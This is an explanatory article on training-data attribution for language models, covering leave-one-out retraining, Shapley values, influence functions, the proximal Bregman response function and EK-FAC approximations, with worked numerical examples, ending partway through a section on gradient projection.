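# Training-data attribution as a way to trace a language model's abilities to their sources

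## What does it mean to trace a model's ability to its training data?

Training-data attribution methods score each document in a language model's training data by how much it contributed to something the model does. That may be a single reply, a fact the model can state, or an ability such as adding numbers. A *document* here is any unit of training text that gets its own score. It may be a whole web page, but researchers often use passages of 512 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The score estimates how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without that document.

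### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. To train the model, developers run it on a document and compute, at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This value is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over the document is the *loss*. Software then computes the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat these steps with more documents.

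The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast and varied collection of text. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others.

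Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters only to improve its predictions of the next token. A model whose parameters carry out addition will better predict what follows "412 + 6 =", so such parameters can develop without anyone writing in a rule for addition. The same process makes the sources of an ability hard to find. Each document affects the model only through small changes to parameters that all the other documents change too, and the finished model contains no record of which document caused which change.

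### Contribution as a counterfactual

What would the model do had it trained without this document? Most of the field defines a document's contribution by that question. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the answer as a difference between two models:

$$\text{Inf}(z) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z))$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $D \setminus z$ is the same data without document $z$, $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters that training produces from a given dataset, and $m$ is the quantity measured on the trained model. A common choice for $m$ is the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt, and the prompt and answer together make up the *query*. The *leave-one-out effect* of $z$ on that query is the value of $m$ for the model trained on $D$ minus its value for the model trained on $D \setminus z$.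 If the answer has a log-probability of −1.0 in the model trained on everything and −1.7 in the model trained without $z$, the effect is +0.7, so the document roughly doubled the answer's probability. A negative effect would mean that the document made the answer less likely.

Finding a text that agrees with a model's answer is also called "attribution", but it is a different task. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports what the model wrote and contributive if the model would have behaved differently without it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any reliable astronomy page corroborates the answer, including a page that appeared after training ended and so cannot have contributed to it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, so the page would also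 corroborate the same answer from any other model.

When a model's answer matches text in its training data, it is easy to mistake the matching text for the source of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a reply from one of the open OLMo models and finds word-for-word matches in everything the model trained on. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, in under five seconds on average. In one case, the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and its calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10 (210) appeared verbatim in the training data. This match doesn't show that the model copied the line, because a model that had learned the general formula from other texts could have written the same line without ever seeing that document. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their matches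 as causes. Matching can also miss real influences, since a document can contribute to an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

"Behaving differently" can be defined in more than one way. If dropping a source changes the moon answer to "3,475,000 meters", the probability of the original wording may have fallen a lot even though the content is the same. If the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content has changed too. Worledge and colleagues want attribution methods to distinguish between these cases. Most existing methods instead measure the change in loss or log-probability, which is far easier to calculate but does not account for meaning.

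### Retraining without a document

One could apply the definition directly by deleting a document, retraining the model from scratch, and comparing the result with the original. But every document needs its own training run. Testing 3.2 billion documents would take about 6,000 years on one machine, even at an unrealistic one minute per run. Developing a single leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

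Leave-one-out retraining takes many training runs even at small scale. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, includes a leave-one-out check on GPT2-small, a language model tiny by present standards, with a training set of only 1,024 passages. Checking 50 of those passages took 2,550 training runs, mostly because the check had to account for randomness in training. Training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models, and a single comparison cannot separate the effect of a missing passage from chance. The check was therefore repeated with 50 random seeds, each used to train one model on the full set and 50 models with one passage removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also treat the spread of outcomes as part of a document's effect. In a small regression example, they found a data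 point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

Even with unlimited computing, leave-one-out would fail to credit the sources of repeated information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that a fact like Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw may appear in dozens of differently worded articles. If any one of them were deleted, the model would probably still give her birthplace correctly. Each article therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero, although together the articles are the entire source of the fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this failure to measure group effects, along with the sensitivity to chance, among the reasons why researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as the ideal.

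One remedy comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Write $V(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the $n$ data points. The value of point $i$ is, up to a constant,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

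A training point's value is the average improvement in performance from adding it to every possible subset of the other points, with equal weight for each subset size. Ghorbani and Zou show that no other formula meets three conditions of fairness. A point that never changes performance must get a value of zero, two points that always help equally must get the same value, and if two performance scores are added together, a point's value for the total must be the sum of its values for each score.

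Suppose two documents state the same fact, and either one is enough to teach it. Leave-one-out gives both a zero. Under the Shapley value, each document earns full credit when it joins an empty set and none when it joins the other, so each ends up with half, which seems more sensible. But computing exact Shapley values requires a training run for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each document added. For 50 documents, it exceeds a quadrillion. Ghorbani and Zou approximated the values by adding data in random orders and stopping each pass once further additions made little difference. In their search for mislabelled examples, leave-one-out did little better than random inspection on two of three models, and Shapley values found the errors sooner on all three.

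Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) took a more statistical approach in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in a standard collection. For each test picture, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts how confidently a classifier will get it right, based only on which training pictures that classifier had seen. The formula gives every training picture a weight and adds up the weights of the pictures present. The predictions correlated with the real outcomes at above 0.99 on fresh random halves. In a harder test, they used the weights to choose which training pictures to remove. For about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 was enough to make newly trained classifiers get the answer wrong. Each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, but nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. The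 usual substitute is the influence function, a formula that estimates a document's effect from the finished model without retraining.

### One answer, one fact, one ability

So far, the target of explanation has mostly been a single answer. An ability is a different sort of target, as a small arithmetic example shows. Adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the sum by 3 gives 156.

The *answer* is the output "156" to that one prompt. A *fact* is a statement that can serve many prompts. For instance, the fact that 52 times 3 is 156 would also help answer how many cards are in three packs. The *ability* is to add and then multiply whatever numbers a prompt contains, including combinations absent from the training data. A correct answer is weak evidence of the ability, because a model could have memorized it.

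In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) built an experiment in which remembering whole problems could not help. They trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of ordinary web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations, stated as bare facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", and two-step problems worked through in several formats. Every two-step problem in the training data had multiplication first and addition second. The test used 200 problems with addition first and multiplication second. The larger model solved all 200. Control models trained without the arithmetic solved none, so the ability depended on the arithmetic documents. Yet a search of the training data for a problem like "take 7, add 45, multiply by 3" would have found nothing, because no document contained a problem of that kind.

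What would it mean to trace this ability? Deleting every document that states 52 times 3 might spoil the answer 156 and leave the other 199 answers alone. That would reveal a source of one answer. To find sources of the ability, one has to measure the model across many problems, for example by the average log-probability of all 200 correct answers, and ask which documents raise the average. A document can help with one problem and do nothing for the average, or even lower it. (The ability has limits of its own: Lee and colleagues' models were accurate only within the range of numbers they had trained on.)

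An ability may also have no particular source documents. Sindlinger and colleagues test attribution by training one model with all the documents that show a given property and another without them. They chose facts and points of grammar that plausibly depend on specific examples, but they concede that a model may instead acquire a property by combining things learned elsewhere, in which case no set of deleted documents fully isolates it. Adding and then multiplying looks like such a case, since one set of documents may supply the operations and another may show how to chain them.

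This is also why it is useful to read the high-scoring documents, and not just identify them. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) argues that if a model worked by splicing together passages from its training data, the documents that most influenced a reply should contain nearly the same thoughts as the reply. If they share only an abstract theme with it, that suggests the model has formed more general concepts. For the arithmetic problem, the contrast would be between documents that give the number 156 and documents that show how to carry a result from one step to the next.

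### From abilities to documents, and back

Training-data attribution starts with a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. One picks a query, or a set of queries that represent an ability, and looks for the training documents that contributed to it. *Reverse attribution* would instead start from the training data, without a query, and work out what abilities the data produced.

Developers have reason to want both, because new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably in training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Tests before release also do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, that ability came from training in coding,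 reasoning and autonomous work, with no training on security tasks. A developer who discovers such an ability would want to know which documents it depends on, and whether removing them would also make the model less useful for ordinary programming.

But that inquiry can start only after a test has revealed the ability, and people write tests for abilities they have already thought of. Security flaws were an obvious thing to check. If nobody has thought of an ability, there is no query to trace, but a method that started from the training documents could at least suggest what to test for.

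## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one document?

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, what adding or removing a document would do. It uses calculus to find how fast the best parameters shift as the document's weight in the training loss increases slightly, then extends that rate to the weight of one whole document.

### From extra weight to a score

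Suppose the training data contain $N$ documents, $z_1$ to $z_N$, and write $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on document $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. In the classical setting, training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on one document $z$. The best parameters then depend on $\epsilon$, and this dependence is the *response function*:

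$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \right]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ these are the original parameters. Every document already has weight $1/N$, so $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. Finding $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ exactly would still take a new training run for every document, but its slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is much easier to get. At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

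$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. If $H$ has an inverse, one can solve for the slope and extend it in a straight line:

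$$\theta^*(\epsilon) \approx \theta^* - \epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A list of parameter shifts means little to a human reader, so the last step translates it into a change in behaviour. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the query's answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change with $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

This is the *influence score* of document $z$ on the query. Dividing it by $N$ gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

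The formula makes most sense from right to left. The document gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, with its sign reversed, is the push that the document exerts on the parameters. It is small if the model already predicts the document well. The inverse Hessian turns that push into an actual shift, given everything else in the training data. The query gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the shift raises or lowers the answer's log-probability. A positive score therefore means that the document made the answer more likely. (Many papers track the query's loss instead, which reverses the sign.)

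The inverse Hessian, the least intuitive of the three factors, accounts for what *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calls the "resistance" of the other training points. Suppose one parameter affects the loss on every document and another affects only the one document in a hundred that is in Welsh. The average loss then curves about a hundred times less along the Welsh parameter, so an equal push moves that parameter about a hundred times further. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared helpful for a test image of a 7. Many of those 7s turned out to be harmful when the Hessian was included, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the classifier less sure of it.

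### Fitting one number

In a simple example, the "documents" are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is its prediction for all of them. The loss is half the squared error, $L(x, \theta) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at their mean, so $\theta^* = 3$.

Suppose we add a second 6 to the data. The document gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1, so the slope of the response function is 3. The extra copy has weight $1/3$, which gives a predicted shift of 1, from 3 to 4. The real shift is only 0.75, since the mean of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The linear prediction is too large because the exact response function, $(3 + 6\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, flattens out as $\epsilon$ grows. The formula underestimates the effect of removing the 6, predicting that $\theta$ would fall to 2 when it would really fall to 1.5.

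With 1,000 copies of each number, the optimum is still 3, but one more 6 has a weight of only $1/3000$. The predicted shift is 0.001 and the true shift is 0.0009997. The approximation therefore works better for large training sets, because one document among billions barely changes the objective.

If the query is the number 5, with $f(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$ in place of a log-probability, then at $\theta = 3$ the query's loss is 2 and the query gradient is $5 - 3 = 2$. The influence score of a 6 is then $-(2)(1)(-3) = 6$. With three data points, this predicts that a second 6 would reduce the query's loss by $6/3 = 2$, to zero, but the true reduction is 1.22. With 3,000 data points, the predicted reduction is 0.002 and the true reduction is 0.0019988. If the query is 2 instead of 5, the score is −3, because another 6 would move $\theta$ away from 2. A training point of exactly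 3 would score zero on every query, since the model already fits it perfectly.

### From outliers to neural networks

Statisticians first used the influence function, which now ranks training documents, to study outliers and tell which estimators a few bad data points could ruin. An estimator is any recipe for computing a number from data. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". For the mean, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the influence function as $x - \mu$, the distance of a data point from the mean, which is the slope of 3 in the example above. This function has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can change the mean by any amount. The influence function of the median does have a limit. If 6 and 6 million are both above the median, they have the same influence on it.

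Early applications were small, such as a 1980 study cited by Koh and Liang that had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning, with ways to compute the score without building the Hessian explicitly. They first tested it on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. A small neural network with 2,616 parameters was a harder case because its training had not fully converged. Koh and Liang took the 100 training images with the highest influence, removed each in turn, and continued training. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

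Koh and Liang also showed why such scores are useful. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients. Three of the four children left had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this data wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from its learned weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of the misclassified children, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

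### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires a unique optimum, a training run that reaches it, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks generally meet none of these conditions. We can see what goes wrong if we change the example so that the model's prediction is the product of two parameters, $a \times b$, much as a neural network multiplies numbers through successive layers.

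The best prediction for 1, 2 and 6 is still 3, but now 1 × 3, 3 × 1 and 1.5 × 2 all give it. These optima lie on a continuous curve of constant loss. The Hessian has zero curvature in the direction of the curve, so it has no inverse and the formula can't be used. Large networks have many such flat directions.

Suppose instead that training stops early, at $a = b = 0.5$, where the prediction is only 0.25. The gradient there is not zero, although the derivation assumed it was. The curvature is also negative in the direction that increases both parameters together, so the loss falls more and more steeply that way. With this Hessian, the formula wrongly estimates that a second 6 would *lower* the model's prediction by about 0.43, when an extra 6 can only raise it.

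The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian and so raises all its curvatures by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the matrix becomes invertible and the most absurd estimates disappear. Koh and Liang used damping for their small network. However, damping is mathematically the same as adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values, and leave-one-out retraining has no such penalty.

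### Evidence of fragility

Koh and Liang's encouraging correlation came from a very small network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested many other networks. They began with a tiny one trained on measurements of iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 when they didn't. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

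Larger image classifiers gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On a collection of colour photographs, most networks had correlations above 0.22. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues tested the 50 highest-scoring training images for each of two test images and found correlations below 0.15.

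The poor ImageNet result may be due to the test as much as to the scores. Basu and colleagues removed an image and then trained for two more epochs (passes through the data). When they trained for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which is large enough to hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. Random variation between runs can also hide a correct prediction, which is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". In their small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of retrained models well.

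### A different target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different optimum, whereas the formula describes a shift from the parameters the model already has.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping holds the parameters near their trained values.
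- **Non-convergence gap.** Retraining can include progress that the original run never got to. In the two-parameter example, training to completion with a second 6 would raise the prediction from 0.25 to 3.75, but 2.75 of that rise would come from finishing the job on the original data.
- **Linearization error.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as when it predicted a shift of 1 instead of 0.75.
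- **Solver error.** For all but tiny networks, software can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

The linearization and solver errors are calculation errors, whereas the three gaps are differences between the two questions being compared. In experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, Bae and colleagues found that the gaps contributed more than the errors. For a two-layer language model, the largest contribution came from non-convergence, which matters here because developers of language models rarely train to a true optimum.

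If influence scores do not estimate the effect of retraining, what do they estimate? Bae and colleagues' answer is the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training actually stopped, and let $h(\theta, x_i)$ be the model's output on training example $i$. The PBRF is

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i), h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

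The term $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, which is zero if the output on example $i$ stays the same and grows as the output moves away. It replaces the ordinary training loss, in effect using the model's current outputs as targets instead of the correct answers. The stopped model therefore already minimizes this loss on the original data. The middle term is the extra weight on document $z$, as before, and the last term is the damping penalty.

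In the two-parameter example, this means replacing each of the targets 1, 2 and 6 with the model's current prediction, 0.25, and then adding a target of 6 with weight $1/3$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the prediction rises by about 1.4.

The matching influence formula uses the damped *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, $G + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^s), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{J}^\top H_{\hat{y}} \mathbf{J}\right]$$

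$\mathbf{J}$ contains the rates at which the model's outputs change with its parameters, and $H_{\hat{y}}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The matrix $G$ omits the part of the true Hessian that arises because the outputs change nonlinearly with the parameters. Common losses curve upwards as a function of the outputs, so $G$ never has negative curvature, and any positive $\lambda$ makes the sum invertible. In the example, the formula now estimates that the extra 6 would raise the prediction by about 1.6, which has the right sign and is close to the exact 1.4.

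Bae and colleagues tested influence scores on networks trained on handwritten digits. For each of 20 random training examples, they compared the influence score with the effect of removing that example alone, as measured by both kinds of retraining and by the PBRF. The table gives the correlations with the influence scores.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
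|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, most of the retraining figures are hard to distinguish from zero, but they are clearly lower than the figures for the PBRF. The match with the PBRF is weaker for rankings, which matter most for picking out top documents. The rank correlation was 0.99 for two of the networks but only 0.52 for LeNet.

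An influence score of this kind thus estimates how much more likely the query's answer would become if the finished model were adjusted to fit one document slightly better, while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a weaker basis for saying that a model would have lacked an ability without a document, because that is a claim about a different training history. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It finds that, in general, the scores can predict only the effect of briefly fine-tuning the model on the altered loss, and that they become less accurate as training continues.

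Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a more favourable theory based on *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of a document's weight through every step of an actual training run. They prove that if training settles into a local minimum, even one of many, the result converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof requires certain conditions on the step sizes and the shape of the loss. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. For language models, convergence is again the problem, since the theorem describes runs that go on long enough to settle. Researchers therefore need to test, by changing the data, whether the scores predict the outcome of retraining a language model.

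### What a local question can miss

Some abilities may depend on a *circuit*, a set of parameters that jointly carry out a computation. A well-studied example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the damped Gauss-Newton formula with an approximation called EK-FAC to reduce the computation. They expect this method to miss the formation of complex circuits because the PBRF stays close to the trained parameters.

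A document full of repeated phrases might help the induction circuit form early in training. By the end of training, the circuit predicts those phrases almost perfectly, so the document's gradient is small and its score probably is too. The PBRF also holds the model's existing predictions in place, which preserves the circuit, so it doesn't capture what would have happened if the circuit had never formed.

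Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that influence depends on the stage of training. They trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. In the earlier stage, the example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Once the network began to tell mammals from birds, "dog" hindered its learning about sparrows. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. Leaving an example out for only a short period did the most damage when its measured influence was at its peak.

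Researchers applied a method that needs no Hessian to saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. The method samples parameter settings near each checkpoint and measures whether the losses on two tokens rise and fall together. Among tokens that continue a repeated pattern, influence began to grow about 128 steps into training, peaked at around 30,000 steps and then declined, in line with earlier findings on when Pythia's induction circuit develops. In a separate small language model, giving such patterns extra weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. Adding up a document's effects over the whole run, as unrolled differentiation does, would include these early stages in the score. But a document that helped at one stage and hurt at another could then have a total near zero.

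## How is the calculation made affordable for a large language model?

The influence formula avoids retraining, but computing two parts of it directly is impractical for a large language model. One is the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 8 billion rows and columns, which no computer can store. The other is the gradient of every document in the training data.

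Doing the calculation in two steps lets software use the inverse Hessian only once per query, however many documents there are. It first multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives a list with one number per parameter. It then takes the dot product of this list with each document's gradient, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Computing a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on that document once. Ranking the whole corpus for one query therefore costs about as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars in 2023. A second query would cost the same again unless the queries could share the work.

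### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The older solution is an algorithm called LiSSA, which approaches the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient in small steps. With $v$ for the query gradient and $\alpha$ for a small constant, it computes

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0 = v$$

and multiplies the final $r$ by $\alpha$. Suppose there is one parameter, the damped curvature is 2 and the query gradient is 1, so the right answer is 1/2. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the values of $r$ are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, and a quarter of 2 is 1/2. LiSSA never has to write out $G$, because software can compute the product of $G$ and a list of numbers from a small batch of documents. But each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and every new query has to start from the beginning.

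Grosse and colleagues instead approximated the Hessian using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which is easy to invert and can be reused for every query. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the rest of the model as fixed. This probably misses influence that passes through the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

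EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own, much smaller Hessian. Each Hessian is still too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights and a Hessian with 16 trillion entries.

The next step splits that matrix into two small factors. For one token, the gradient of a weight is the product of two numbers: the input that the weight multiplies, and the rate at which the loss changes with the output that the weight feeds into. Write $a$ for the list of inputs and $g$ for the list of output gradients. The layer's Gauss-Newton Hessian is an average of products of these quantities, and EK-FAC replaces the average of the products with a product of averages:

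$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. (To make the average equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian, software computes $g$ with next tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the real next tokens.) In the example, $A$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and $S$ is 4,000 by 4,000, so together they have 17 million entries. The approximation would be exact for a single token if the inputs and the output gradients were statistically independent.

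Software then finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor of that stretching or shrinking. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Pairing an eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$ gives an eigenvector of $A \otimes S$, so two manageable calculations supply all 4 million eigenvectors for the layer.

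An earlier method, K-FAC, estimates the curvature in each direction by multiplying the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each product with the measured average of the squared gradient along that direction. This correction matters for text because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens. In a document of 512 tokens, the squared gradient is on average 512 times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are unrelated, and 512 squared, or about 262,000, times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected directions related to grammatical roles to be closer to the first case and directions related to a document's topic closer to the second, so no single rescaling of K-FAC would suit both.

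The last steps are damping and inversion. Let the columns of $Q$ be the eigenvectors and let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of measured curvatures. Then

$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx Q (\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^\top v$$

Software splits the query gradient into components along the eigenvectors, divides each component by that direction's curvature plus $\lambda$, and adds the results together. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If the average is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1, so a component along a direction with a curvature of 9.9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one along a direction with no curvature grows tenfold.

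Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications. The method also uses a lot of memory. For the layer in the example, the eigenvectors and curvatures come to 21 million numbers, about five times the number of weights in the layer, so Grosse and colleagues had to divide the layers of their largest models into smaller blocks.

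### Checking EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues tested these approximations against the PBRF, the local adjustment of the finished model that influence scores are meant to estimate. They used small networks trained on regression data and images, and a language model with 810 million parameters. For the small networks, they computed influence scores for 500 random training examples and correlated them with the PBRF. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

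EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA in every task, and both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients with no Hessian. For ten queries, EK-FAC was much faster than LiSSA, even counting the time to fit it. On the language model, the top documents from EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with the query, while those from the plain dot product had no noticeable relation to the query.

These tests do not cover retraining. The largest model tested had 810 million parameters, but Grosse and colleagues went on to use the method on a model with 52 billion.

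### Computing fewer document gradients

The simplest way to compute fewer document gradients is to discard most documents beforehand. Grosse and colleagues tried a variant of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the tokens they share with a query and gives rare tokens more weight. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a shared token adds 13.8 to a document's score if it occurs in only ten documents and 0.7 if it occurs in half of them. For each query, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring documents and computed gradients only for those.

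Computing influence scores only for documents found by a keyword search reduces computation but biases the results. A document that helped the model in an abstract way but shares few words with the query never gets a score. Results for different queries are also hard to compare, because they may differ due to the keyword search rather than the model.

Another option is to compute each document's gradient once and use it for many queries, since the gradient doesn't depend on the query. Software can take the gradient's dot product with every query's list of numbers, then discard the gradient. Storing the queries' lists takes a lot of memory, because each is about as long as the model's list of parameters. Grosse and colleagues compressed the lists by approximating each layer's part as a matrix of rank 32, a sum of 32 products of one column and one row. This leaves 160,000 numbers for the layer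 with 4 million weights. The compression barely changed the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, and it let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

Batching lets queries share computation, but a full pass over the corpus still required too much of it, so Grosse and colleagues scanned a random sample. To choose its size, they estimated how many unfiltered documents they would have to scan to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from the keyword search. Extrapolating from the distribution of scores, they arrived at about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the sample probably missed documents more influential than some of those they reported.

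### Storing compressed gradients

Saving every document's gradient would let later queries run without further passes through the model, but full gradients are too large to save. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one document's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at half precision, so the gradients for a billion tokens of text in 512-token documents would take up about 31 petabytes.

Projection methods shorten each gradient first. They multiply it by a matrix $P$ with a few thousand rows, often filled with random numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The score then becomes

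$$(P g_{\text{query}})^\top (P H P^\top)^{-1} (P g_{\text{document}})$$

The Hessian shrinks too, so projection reduces both costs at once. An early method of this kind, TRAK, projects the whole gradient with one enormous matrix. For 8 billion parameters and 4,000 rows, that matrix alone would take up 128 terabytes, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

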